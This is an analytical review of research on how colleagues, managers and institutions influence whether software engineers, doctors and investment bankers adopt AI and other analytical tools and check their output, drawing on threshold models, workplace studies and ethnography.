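Here r(t) is the share of the group who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined, the participants at the next step will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

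Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99 for how many others must riot before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

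More realistic groups can behave the same way. If thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the curve widens, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. A manager who sees many agent users on one team and hardly any on another may therefore be wrong to conclude that the second team is more sceptical.

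The Microsoft data fit this model in one respect: the more colleagues used the tool, the more likely an engineer was to start using it. But the same pattern would appear if every engineer were reacting to something outside the group. Granovetter uses Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain. He adds that a threshold model is of little interest when most people would act regardless of others, or would never act.

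The published figures also don't show whether a cascade was fragile. That depends on the exact spread of thresholds, including any gap like the missing person with threshold 1 in Granovetter's example. The study reports only average differences between broad bands. It probably also leaves out the engineers with the lowest thresholds, because the researchers excluded everyone who had started using the agent before 5 January. The logs may misstate exposure, since they record a colleague's use whether or not anybody saw it. Granovetter noted that when adopters keep quiet, other people may not know that their thresholds have been reached, and the process stalls. Engineers who hide their use for fear of seeming less competent could stall adoption in this way.

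Researchers could test the model more directly with logs like Microsoft's. Granovetter proposed estimating each person's threshold from the number of people who had adopted before them. Thresholds estimated this way will always reproduce the sequence they came from, so a real test has to predict adoption in a new group. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions beat ordinary statistical methods only when those characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds. Researchers could run a similar test at Microsoft by fitting the model in some divisions and predicting uptake in the rest.

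Real cascades may also be sturdier than the one in the square. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) drops the assumption that people act exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Instead, the chance of acting rises gradually and is 50% at the threshold. With one of the paper's settings, a person with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only one other person has joined. The altered crowd contains two such people, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of them joins at that point. In the paper's simulations, a little of this randomness removed most of the fragility. The gradual rise in odds at Microsoft looks more like this version, although a mixture of engineers with sharp but different thresholds would also produce a gradual average.

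A threshold describes how people behave, which can differ from what they think is right. Granovetter's example is a study of delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong and did not much want to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. If skipping checks on AI output works the same way, a team could stop checking even though most of its members would prefer to continue.

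### Evidence from other workplaces

The Microsoft study covers four months at one company, which also makes the tool. Other studies give some idea of how far its results apply elsewhere, though they measure different things.

*Seniority, Spillovers, and AI-Enhanced Code Contributions* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how senior developers' example affects juniors. The study covered 743 developers at a large company that introduced GitHub Copilot in phases during 2024, and linked daily use of the tool to seniority and to commits, which are saved changes to code. Developers made more commits after adopting Copilot, and seniors gained more than juniors. Juniors gained more if they worked with senior teammates who actively used it.

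Ye and colleagues interpret the result for juniors as a spillover from their seniors, which is plausible because a junior can learn from a senior which tasks to give the tool and how to phrase them. The phased introduction makes the effect of access to Copilot easier to estimate, but it does not rule out shared circumstances as an explanation, because seniors still decided how actively to use it. They may have used it most in teams whose work suited it, where juniors would have gained anyway. Juniors might also make more commits if they learned from seniors to accept suggestions without reading them.

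Researchers disagree about who gains most from these tools. Across three experiments described by MIT Sloan, recent hires and juniors with access to Copilot completed 27 to 39% more tasks, while more senior developers completed 8 to 13% more. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analyzed code by 160,097 developers and found, as Ye's study did, that the benefits seemed to go to experienced people. If a junior's gain depends partly on the seniors nearby, who gains most could differ between workplaces, but these results don't establish that it does.

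*Peer Influence Can Make or Break Your AI Rollout*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by other Microsoft researchers, examines how peers and leaders influence AI use. According to PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more*, 88% of the quarter of employees who used AI most called their local peers highly influential, compared with 50% of the quarter who used it least. Peer influence would explain this difference, but heavy users may also report more influence because they talk about AI more with colleagues. PEX Network also presents a map of a 1,100-person division of a services company in which weekly AI users cluster together. It takes the map as evidence of peer influence, but homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other, would produce the same pattern.

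In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, both a survey and interviews suggested that social influence had little effect on whether developers kept using generative AI. This fits the Microsoft results, where colleagues' example was more weakly associated with continued use than with first use. Another possible explanation is that people don't always notice their own reasons, since few would say they use a tool because a colleague does.

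### Use, output and checking

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also measured how the agents affected output. For engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January, they estimated how many pull requests the group would have merged without it, based on the records of engineers who never used one. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5 to 33.7%), and the gain had not clearly faded by the end of April. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, they found no significant change, as expected. In a separate comparison, engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they used none, although they may have used it most in weeks with easier work.

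Microsoft, which employs the authors, has a stake in these results because it sells AI tools and owns GitHub. The study found about twice the gain from GitHub's agent as from its competitor's (24.9% against 11.4%), although public comparisons at the time generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. The authors disclose that they work for Microsoft and say this may have shaped their questions and interpretation. The finding about colleagues favors Microsoft's product less directly, but the authors' resulting advice, to make engineers' use of agents visible to one another, would also increase use. Outsiders could not repeat the analysis without Microsoft's usage logs and personnel records. The authors also used GitHub Copilot to write the code behind every numerical result and to draft the paper. They say they verified the code, but readers cannot check this.

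The study did not measure whether engineers checked what the agents wrote, which is its most serious limit for anyone interested in how trust spreads. A colleague normally reviews a pull request before it is merged, but a merged pull request counts the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or a few seconds. LeadDev quotes a code review specialist who warns that engineers are approving AI-written changes after only a cursory look. Murphy-Hill and colleagues name the quality of the extra code as the pressing open question. They surveyed people who had attended an internal event on agents and received 609 responses. The survey asked whether the tools demanded more oversight, but they used the answers as illustration and did not count how many people checked the agents' work. One respondent thought the agents suited senior developers, who can review the result for "correctness, completeness,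 and sanity". Another worried about how junior colleagues would learn to recognise poor output.

Engineers who have learned from a colleague to approve whatever the agent produces therefore count as users, just like engineers who have learned to read every change and run the tests. Those who don't check the agent's work save time, so they may well merge more pull requests.

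## How doctors weigh colleagues and guidelines when deciding to rely on AI

Microsoft's logs recorded what engineers did but not why. In most research on doctors, they explain in interviews and surveys why they would rely on an AI tool, but nobody records what they then do. Their reasons are still useful because they include influences that logs miss, such as a colleague's story about the tool or the fear of a lawsuit.

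### A chest X-ray tool in a Singapore clinic

For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that introduced an AI tool in January 2025. Before then, the clinic's doctors usually waited about an hour for a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) to report on a chest X-ray. The tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, now analyses every X-ray first, highlighting suspicious areas on a heat map and sorting the X-rays into normal and abnormal.

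If the result is normal, the clinic doctor can look at the X-ray and send the patient home straight away. A radiologist still reports on the X-ray by the next day, and the clinic calls the patient back if necessary. If the result is abnormal, the X-ray moves up the radiologist's queue for a report the same day. Doctors can depart from either route by asking for an early report on a "normal" X-ray or acting at once on an "abnormal" one.

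The clinic set the tool to miss few abnormalities, which meant accepting more false alarms. In an earlier test at this setting, it flagged 93.2% of abnormal X-rays, but also 28.3% of normal ones. During ten weeks in 2025, it flagged 410 of the clinic's 587 X-rays, or 70%.

Twenty of the 31 doctors who had used the tool took part in the study, ten in individual interviews and ten in two focus groups. One said a "herd effect" would probably make her hold back if many colleagues were not using the tool. Another said he would want to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. He would learn something about the tool from his colleagues' opinions, but she might learn only about her colleagues' habits. Some doctors were unenthusiastic for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One saw no need to change the way he worked, and another thought an hour and a half was a reasonable wait for a radiologist's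 report, so anyone who copied these two would be copying their preference for the old routine.

Doctors also passed on success stories. One had heard that the tool detected a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which can make it collapse) and that the patient then got care. But a colleague objected that wide use doesn't make a tool correct, and that she herself would have to call the patient back after a mistake. Kuang and colleagues conclude that peers helped build confidence in the tool without overriding doctors' sense of individual responsibility.

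The institution's backing appeared to be the strongest influence within the clinic's culture, followed by the continued involvement of radiologists and then by peers. One doctor found the tool more credible "when the whole institution has put weight behind it" and assumed that safeguards came with that backing. Another said that people do what their superiors tell them and nobody asks why. The first doctor had come to trust the tool, but people can obey an order to use it without trusting it. The radiologists' opinion counted partly because they had taught the clinic's doctors to read X-rays.

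This ranking comes from interviews with 20 people at one clinic. A physician at their workplace interviewed them about a programme that one of the researchers had helped introduce. The interview guide also covered group norms, so the doctors may not have raised their colleagues' influence unprompted.

### Colleagues and guidelines in surveys

Respondents to a much larger French survey also gave institutions more weight than peers. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (Bouali, Domart and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 756 people, 58% of them cardiologists, between December 2024 and March 2025. Sixty percent said they would adopt AI if guidelines endorsed it, and 25% if colleagues used it successfully.

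The 60% includes both people who would wait for a professional body and people who would read the trials themselves, because the category covered scientific evidence as well as clinical guidelines. It therefore measures more than deference to institutions. One of the survey's tables also reports that 84.6% of respondents "would adopt if colleagues succeed". That is almost exactly the 60% plus the share who named colleagues' success, so the label is probably wrong and the figure includes everyone who named either condition. The finding that social influence was more common among cardiologists, women and people aged 40 or under probably uses the same combined measure. If so, it doesn't show which of them copy their peers.

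Such answers probably understate how much doctors imitate colleagues. Doctors are taught to base their practice on evidence, so citing guidelines is the respectable answer, and copying a colleague may feel like good sense rather than influence. A doctor may also hear about a guideline from a colleague, or take it seriously only once the rest of the department follows it, and still name the guideline as the reason. Three-quarters of the respondents who already used AI every week named guidelines or colleagues' success as a condition for adopting it. Their tools may have met that condition, but some respondents may have been describing how doctors ought to decide rather than how they had decided.

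*Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that social influence came through institutional culture rather than direct peer pressure. This fits the French ranking but has the same problem, because much of a hospital's culture is what colleagues do and expect of one another.

A survey of dental care in Saudi Arabia by Rifaat, AlNassar and colleagues (2026), *Patient and dental practitioner acceptance of artificial intelligence in dental care*, seems to show the reverse order. Half of the practitioners who answered named peer recommendations as the main influence on their trust in AI, and only 5.6% named scientific evidence. The survey included 79 practitioners, 37 of them dentists, but the paper does not report how many answered this question. All five reported percentages fit a total of 18 answers, with nine people choosing peers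 and one choosing evidence. The result may therefore rest on 18 people, which is too few to offset the French result.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions. A senior cancer nurse said her trust would depend on whether the hospital's leaders trusted the tool, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." An emergency doctor in his second year liked the idea of AI as "a silent supervisor", while a consultant surgeon worried that junior doctors would not feel able to question an error the AI presented confidently. The interviews don't establish how common these views are, because the study included few people from each profession and many were discussing tools they had not yet used.

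### Common use as legal protection

Doctors may also follow common practice because they expect it to protect them if a patient is harmed. One of the Singapore doctors thought a widely used tool with a reputation for high standards would help in a doctor's defence, but a tool still on trial would not. In Jordan, a psychiatrist did not know whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable for harm caused by bad AI advice. Several other participants said they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended. These are doctors' beliefs about the law, and neither study examined what courts decide.

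If these beliefs are widespread, using AI is the kind of choice Granovetter described, in which each person's risk falls as more people join in. While few doctors use a tool, each user feels exposed, which keeps the number of users low. Once most doctors use it, those who ignore it may feel exposed instead. A senior cardiologist in Jordan already expected that if he overruled the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it. He also expected to bear the responsibility if he followed it and it was wrong. A doctor in his position has a reason to follow a common tool even when his own judgment is better. The Saudi survey gives a little evidence of public opinion. Its 365 respondents from outside the health professions were asked whether a practitioner should face a penalty for not following AI recommendations when a patient is harmed, and their average score was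 about 2.8 out of 5, slightly below neutral.

Legal protection of this kind depends on how common the tool is, and only indirectly on how accurate it is. It also does not settle how carefully a doctor has to check the output. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) collects clinicians' accounts of AI scribes, which draft consultation notes. One clinician asked whether an error in a note would be the clinician's fault for not reviewing it carefully enough, or the developer's. Fear of liability would encourage checking if courts blamed the clinician, but if courts accepted common practice as a defence and most colleagues skimmed their notes, clinicians who skimmed would be protected.

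Doctors at the Singapore clinic had fairly mild legal worries, probably because a radiologist reported on every X-ray and shared the responsibility. One doctor said it would be "quite unfair" to remove the radiologists and leave family doctors with all the responsibility. The rule that a radiologist must read every X-ray therefore makes doctors more willing to act on the tool's results, even if it doesn't increase their trust in the tool.

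### Three departments that treated disagreement differently

The best evidence on what doctors do when they disagree with an AI tool comes from an older study. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina describe observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They watched the radiologists check the AI's results in more than 1,000 cases over ten months, and few later researchers have observed this checking directly. AI tools were much less common then. According to a 2025 census by the Royal College of Radiologists, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, 75% of radiology departments now use AI to identify features on scans.

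In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgment before they opened the AI tool's result. The result usually differed from their judgment, and none of the tools included an explanation.

The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancer. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring layers of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist found three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". It regularly led the chest radiologists to change their minds, and they felt more certain of their diagnosis even when they overruled the tool.

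In the breast department, each radiologist assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each case. They glanced at the tool's marks and usually dismissed them, because many were on scars or harmless specks of calcium. If something worried them and the tool had not marked it, they still considered it suspicious.

Radiologists in the third department estimated the age of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that had one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave more precise answers, such as 11 years and 8 months, and the radiologists could not see where the extra months came from. When they checked the X-ray against the book again, they learned nothing new, and they rarely changed their estimate.

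Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest department regularly used the AI results. Chest radiologists were afraid of missing nodules, and the tool helped them avoid this. They had more time for each case than the breast radiologists, who were under extreme pressure. They could also examine a disputed spot from many angles in a detailed scan, whereas the bone-age radiologists had a single flat image. A radiologist who can't investigate a disagreement has little choice but to accept or ignore the tool's result.

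Each department therefore had its own habit of checking, but the habits may not have spread by imitation. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and all three departments viewed AI positively. Juniors could have learned from their seniors, who often explained their reasoning aloud to them. But colleagues who shared the same images and time limits could have developed the same habit independently, as pedestrians in Weber's example all open their umbrellas because it is raining. Lebovitz and colleagues did not trace who had learned from whom.

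The radiologists' habits did not match the tools' published accuracy either. In published tests, the bone-age tool matched radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal development in over 95% of cases, yet the radiologists rarely used its results. They may have had little reason to, since a difference of a few months in estimated bone age often leaves the verdict unchanged. It is also unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss so many marks, because the hospital did not have full information on what later happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist recalled a woman because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after further images. Following the tool might have spared her the recall, but the colleague could have been wrong.

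### How newer tools settle into departments

Newer studies describe how habits develop after a tool arrives, though mostly through interviews. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 43 interviews at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after it introduced a tool for chest scans. At first, the staff's concerns were mainly about the organisation. During and after the introduction, they talked more about accuracy, too much information and how the tool fitted with other systems. A year on, some used it as a second safety check after doing their own reading, which resembles the chest department's practice in the US study. Inconsistent performance, poor communication and legal uncertainty limited the trust of others. Only nine people took part in more than one round of interviews, so some of the change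 may reflect differences in who was interviewed.

The Singapore doctors said that an open mind and a clear purpose for the tool mattered most when they decided whether to try it, while accuracy and usefulness mattered more afterwards. At Microsoft, too, managers' example was more closely linked to first use than to continued use. In both settings, other people's influence seems to weaken as users gain their own experience, although the doctors' accounts rely on memory.

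In 2022 and 2023, Galsgaard and Buch observed work at two Danish hospitals and interviewed 14 people. They report in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices* (2025) that staff learned through daily work when to trust, question or override their AI tools. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025) reports that training within the hospital and changes to working routines helped staff in a Swedish department adopt a new tool. Both studies suggest that a department can teach people how to handle AI, but neither separates the effect of colleagues' example from that of training or experience.

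The study of AI scribes comes closest to describing colleagues who teach one another. One clinician said that informatics experts in the group had shown the others how to use the tool well. Another reviewed every note and corrected missing details and dates, but did not mention learning to do this from anyone.

### Whether colleagues or institutions track accuracy

Doctors seem most open to their colleagues' example when deciding whether to try an optional tool. They look to an institution when they cannot test the tool themselves or want someone to share the blame for a mistake. They cannot reliably judge the tool's accuracy from either source.

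A colleague's report of one success, like the pneumothorax story, is weak evidence of how accurate a tool is. A tool that catches 93% of abnormalities is only about 1.16 times as likely to catch a given one as a tool that catches 80%. At a clinic that takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, doctors would have plenty of such stories about either tool.

Doctors at the clinic also see the tool's false alarms far more often than its misses. If half of the 587 X-rays were abnormal, the same share that the published error rates imply for the earlier test, and the tool again caught 93.2% of the abnormalities, it missed about 20 and raised about 136 false alarms. Across 31 doctors, that averages more than four false alarms and less than one miss each in ten weeks. The doctors complained that the tool flagged too much, so their shared opinion was right about the more common error. Misses are also easier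 to overlook, because a designated doctor reviews the next day's reports and the doctor who sent the patient home may not hear about a miss.

An institution can do better because it can test a tool on hundreds of X-rays with known answers. The Singapore researchers did this and adjusted the tool's settings accordingly, so doctors who trusted the institution were relying indirectly on test results. In Jordan, participants complained that nobody had validated AI tools on local patients, so the nurse who would trust whatever her hospital trusted might be relying on a hospital without such results.

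Even a good test may not predict how a tool performs in daily use. If half of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal, the tool flagged 47% of the normal ones, compared with 28% in the test. For the two rates to match, about 64% of the X-rays would have to be abnormal, which seems high for primary care. Kuang and colleagues did not measure accuracy in routine use, so the reason for the high number of flags is unknown.

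Staff can also pick up an institution's confidence in a tool without learning the details behind it. One doctor said she had heard that the tool had high sensitivity, meaning it catches a large share of abnormal X-rays, and this reassured her that a "normal" result was most likely right. But sensitivity doesn't measure how often "normal" results are correct. In the test, 91.3% of them were, so "most likely" was accurate, but nearly one in eleven was wrong.

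Still, the doctors' reliance matched the tool's strengths in one respect. Many found it most useful for clearing normal X-rays, and some preferred to wait for the radiologist when it flagged an abnormality. In the test, only 76.7% of "abnormal" results were correct. Since the programme began, the doctors could compare the tool's results with radiologists' reports, and several said they came to trust it when the two agreed.

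## How senior bankers' habits shaped whether juniors questioned their tools

Investment bankers, who value companies and advise on buying and selling them, rarely get a correct answer to compare with their own, whereas doctors who doubt an AI tool's reading of an X-ray can often wait for a radiologist's report. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) describes two years of fieldwork on how four groups in one investment bank decided that an analysis was good enough to use.

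The bankers used analytical software with built-in algorithms, not language models. The fieldwork was part of a doctoral dissertation from 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Such software follows rules that its makers wrote, so a banker could in principle find out how it reached a figure, whereas nobody can yet fully explain how a language model reaches an answer.

Anthony used ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among people at work. Like the observations of radiologists in the US hospital, this method can show what people do as well as what they say they do. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018), the dissertation, describes the bankers as having no theoretical or physical way to test their results. An engineer can check a computer's design for a bridge against the laws of mechanics, or load a model of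 it until it breaks. Bankers have no comparable law that determines what a company is worth, and the price a buyer finally pays may depend partly on the bankers' own analysis.

### One valuation done in two ways

Anthony uses the term "validating practices" for whatever people do to confirm that an analysis is trustworthy. In this bank, these practices involved assembling an analysis and interpreting it. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do investment banking, lists typical steps in an analysis, such as gathering a company's financial figures, projecting them forward and modelling its cash flows, which are mostly assembling. Interpreting means judging what the result shows about the company and whether to believe it.

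Some groups partitioned the work, with juniors assembling the analysis and running the software, and only seniors interpreting the output. Other groups used what Anthony calls co-construction, in which juniors also interpreted the analysis they assembled, while seniors made their own interpretation and gave juniors feedback on their reasoning and choices.

An invented example shows how the same analysis could go in each kind of group. The owner of a water company wants to know what it would sell for. It should produce $30 million in cash next year, and that amount should grow by 2% a year. For a company that grows steadily for ever, a simple formula gives the value:

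value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors demand for the risk they take. The software starts with 4%, the return on a safe government bond, and adds 5% multiplied by a risk score. A score of 1 means a company's shares rise and fall exactly as much as the market. The software measures a score of 0.7 from the share prices of similar water companies, then moves it a third of the way towards 1, to 0.8, because extreme scores are often partly due to chance and tend to drift back towards the average. The required return is therefore 8%, and the company is worth 30 ÷ 0.06, or $500 million.

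The adjustment is a sensible default for most companies. But a regulator sets this company's prices, so its low score may reflect a business that really is safer than average. With the measured score of 0.7, the required return would be 7.5% and the value about $545 million.

In a partitioned group, a junior collects the accounts, enters the figures, runs the software and compares every input with the original documents. The senior compares the software's $500 million valuation with recent sales of other water companies and finds it reasonable. To be safe, the senior asks what would happen if growth were half a point lower or higher. The junior runs the software again and reports a range from $462 million to $545 million. The senior approves the analysis, and it goes to the client.

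Both bankers have worked carefully, but neither knows about the adjustment. With the measured score, the same test of growth would have given a range of $500 million to $600 million. Each may assume the other knows how the figure was produced, the junior because the senior approved it and the senior because the junior ran the software.

In a co-construction group, the junior has to bring an opinion along with the figure. Suppose the junior thinks $500 million is about right. The senior asks why a company with guaranteed customers should be nearly as risky as the average one. The junior can't answer from the output, so they look up how the software calculates risk and find the adjustment. The two may still decide to keep it, but they now know that it changes the figure by $45 million, and they can tell the client.

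### What the bankers understood

In the partitioned groups, bankers of both ranks routinely black boxed the algorithms, trusting them without understanding them. Bankers in the co-construction groups were aware of the algorithms and understood what effect they could have. This didn't require being able to reproduce every calculation. In the example, a banker only needs to know that the software adjusts the risk score and that this lowers the price.

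Anthony found that black boxing influenced the bankers' analyses and held back the juniors' expertise, which affected their careers. This may be because juniors who spend several years entering figures get no practice in interpreting them, which is the work seniors in their group do. If these juniors are promoted anyway, they may supervise new juniors without understanding the software either, and the habit could continue after the bankers who started it have left.

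Bankers could validate an analysis without understanding the calculation, which is the most important finding for anyone who wants AI output checked. Black boxing in this bank differed from automation bias because the partitioned groups did scrutinise their results. A team can faithfully follow a strict checking norm and still miss a whole class of errors.

More checks of the same kind would not help much. Suppose a typing error has turned $30 million into $300 million, and three people review the analysis. If each independently has an 80% chance of noticing the error, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the software makes an unsuitable adjustment that none of them knows about, all three will miss it every time, unless it makes the result look implausible. Rerunning the software doesn't expose the problem either, because the adjustment will be the same.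 A manager who counts sign-offs or hours of review would see no difference between the two kinds of group.

Black boxing can still be reasonable. Nobody has time to study every tool, and a bank may employ specialists to examine its models, as regulators often require. But a specialist who approves the risk adjustment as a general default doesn't know that somebody will later apply it to a water company. The bankers on the deal know about the company, so at least one of them also has to know about the adjustment. Co-construction makes that more likely, but it takes up senior bankers' time and adds work for juniors, who according to *BankerToolBench* already work extremely long hours to tight deadlines.

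### Whether status explains who asks questions

Anthony also published a theory of how status affects people's response to a new tool, in a 2018 *Academy of Management Review* paper titled *To question or accept?* Anthony argues that software increasingly contains assumptions that professionals would once have made themselves, and that the status dynamics among colleagues help determine whether they try to understand those assumptions or simply accept them.

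Status could discourage questions. A junior who asks where the 8% comes from may look ignorant, or may seem to be challenging the senior who chose the software. Seniors also have reputations to protect. Beane and Anthony (2024), in *Inverted Apprenticeship*, compared investment bankers with surgeons and found that senior people were under strong pressure not to spend time on full training in a new technology, or even to be seen doing so, because their position implied that they were already experts.

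The evidence from the bank doesn't fit well with a simple version of the theory, in which low status stops people from asking questions. All four groups had juniors and seniors, but only some black boxed their tools, so a difference in rank was not enough to stop people asking. Low status was also not the only obstacle, because the seniors in the partitioned groups didn't understand the software either.

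Status may instead have worked through the division of tasks. A junior who asks what a number means is straying into the senior's job if only seniors interpret results, but is doing their own job if juniors have to defend an interpretation. This explanation fits all four groups, but so does one that leaves status out, which is that people who never have to explain a number have little reason to find out where it came from, however secure they feel. A bank could separate the two by letting juniors in partitioned groups ask about the software anonymously. If many did, fear of looking foolish had probably been holding them back, but if hardly any did, they probably had no use for the answers.

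The case is also a weak test because the same researcher developed the theory and did the fieldwork for one dissertation. An independent team might have noticed different things.

Beane and Anthony give another reason to doubt that juniors can learn good habits simply by watching seniors. They describe "inverted apprenticeships", in which seniors learned a new technology through their dealings with juniors. Seniors kept or improved their position in all four patterns the researchers identified, but they varied widely in how well they learned to use the technology. Most of the patterns also made it harder for the most junior people to learn. A senior's authority over an analysis is therefore poor evidence that the senior understands the tool behind it, although a newcomer in a partitioned group has little other evidence. In a co-construction group, the senior's questions also show juniors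 what to ask.

### Other reasons the groups could differ

Four groups in one bank are too few to treat the link between partitioning work and black boxing tools as a general rule before others have found it elsewhere. If two of the groups partitioned their work, and two of the four black boxed their tools for unrelated reasons, the same two groups would still have done both one time in six. This calculation undervalues the fieldwork, because a researcher who watches people for two years sees how they reach their conclusions as well as which groups end up alike.

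The groups may have done different kinds of work. Some analyses depend on one debatable assumption, and bankers who prepare them every week would learn to look for it. Others follow a standard format in which the software's defaults seldom matter. In the US hospital, radiologists investigated the AI's results when the scans gave them a way to do so. The work could have shaped the bankers' habits in the same way.

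Different people may also have joined each group. Through homophily, juniors who like to know how things work might seek out seniors who discuss their reasoning, and seniors might pick juniors who resemble them. Such juniors might have asked about the algorithms wherever they worked. Cause could also run the other way, since seniors may let juniors interpret an analysis only once the juniors have shown that they understand the software.

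Another essay in Anthony's dissertation gives some evidence that a group's work does not fully determine how it uses its tools. Anthony followed one group over time and found that departures prompted changes in how it used technology. A group's work probably changes less when one member leaves than it varies from one group to another, so the finding suggests that particular people help keep a habit going. However, people may leave because business is poor or a strategy has changed, and either could by itself change how the group uses its tools.

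A bank could get stronger evidence by assigning new juniors to groups at random and testing them a year later on what their software assumes. Randomisation would address differences in who joins which group. To rule out differences in the work as an explanation, the bank would also have to ask some partitioned groups to let juniors interpret their own analyses, then compare them with similar groups that carried on as before.

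### Generative AI in banks

Banks have since given their staff generative AI, which produces text, code or analyses on request. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of the evidence, the first large deployments were often for finding and summarising information rather than making investment decisions. Morgan Stanley used GPT-4 to answer financial advisers' questions from the firm's own research, with links to the source documents. A later version for investment bankers, traders and researchers draws on tens of thousands of reports.

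Links make one validating practice much easier, since a banker can open the report and confirm the figure. But a banker could follow every link in an answer, find every figure correct and never learn that the system left out a report that contradicts it. Anthony observed the same gap between validating and understanding with older software.

Other features of the bank study may not apply to AI. Anthony, Bechky and Fayard (2023), in *“Collaborating” with AI*, argue that AI differs from the technologies earlier researchers studied and needs to be studied as part of a system that includes its design, introduction and use. In the water company example, the junior solved the puzzle by looking up a rule. If a language model had built the valuation, the junior could still find an odd risk score in the spreadsheet and argue about it with the senior. But there might be no written rule they could use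 to work out why the model produced that score, or whether it would produce the same one for the next client. Co-construction could therefore still expose a bad assumption, but it would teach juniors less about when to expect another.

Generative AI could also do much of the assembling. In January 2025, Goldman Sachs launched an assistant to automate data retrieval, financial modelling and report drafting, according to a CNBC story cited in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025). Junior bankers have long complained about such work, but Bloomberg Law's *Junior Bankers Say Grunt Work Matters as AI Takes On Hated Tasks* (2025) reports that some now worry about what they will miss by skipping it.

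Anthony's findings suggest that this worry is only partly justified. Juniors in the partitioned groups did plenty of assembling and still didn't understand their tools, so assembling alone taught them little about the algorithms. But the juniors who did understand their tools had also done the assembling, so the study can't show that interpreting alone would be enough. How well juniors understand their tools will depend largely on what banks give them to do instead of assembling. Marc Cooper, who runs the investment bank Solomon Partners, argues that young bankers will need to know where an analysis's assumptions can fail, and that firms should provide structured teaching and direct access to senior bankers. This resembles co-construction, but it is one executive's recommendation, not a description of what banks do.

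Formal training is already widespread. JPMorgan has required generative AI training for every new employee since 2024, and Citi began teaching most of its workforce to write prompts in September 2025, according to the CFA Institute (2025). A prompt-writing course mainly teaches people to get an output. Whether they also learn to question it probably depends on the group they join afterwards.

Seniors who use generative AI themselves can reverse the partitioned arrangement. Reitz's *I am a senior quant in an investment bank* is a first-person account of a bank where the most senior people send technical specifications of up to 200 pages that AI has evidently written. The documents are full of errors, and their senders take offence at even gentle criticism. The quant, a specialist in financial mathematics with more than ten years' experience, has stopped challenging them, and now feeds the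 documents into an AI tool and carries out the recommendations as well as possible, including some that are bound to cause trouble later.

This is one person's complaint, and the senders might describe their documents differently. But it fits Anthony's idea that status affects whether people question or accept what a tool produces. It also adds a possibility that the bank study did not bring out, which is that someone can understand a tool's errors and accept its output anyway, as the quant does. In a workplace like this one, teaching people more about the tool would not be enough to make them speak up.

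## Teaching trainee doctors to check AI when they know the tools better

In the bank, seniors made the juniors who understood the software interpret and defend its results. Senior doctors also teach by questioning, but many have used chatbots less than their trainees have. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) proposed a way for these doctors to supervise AI use. According to *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025), a notice from Boscardin's university, UCSF, many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers, who will have to learn alongside them.

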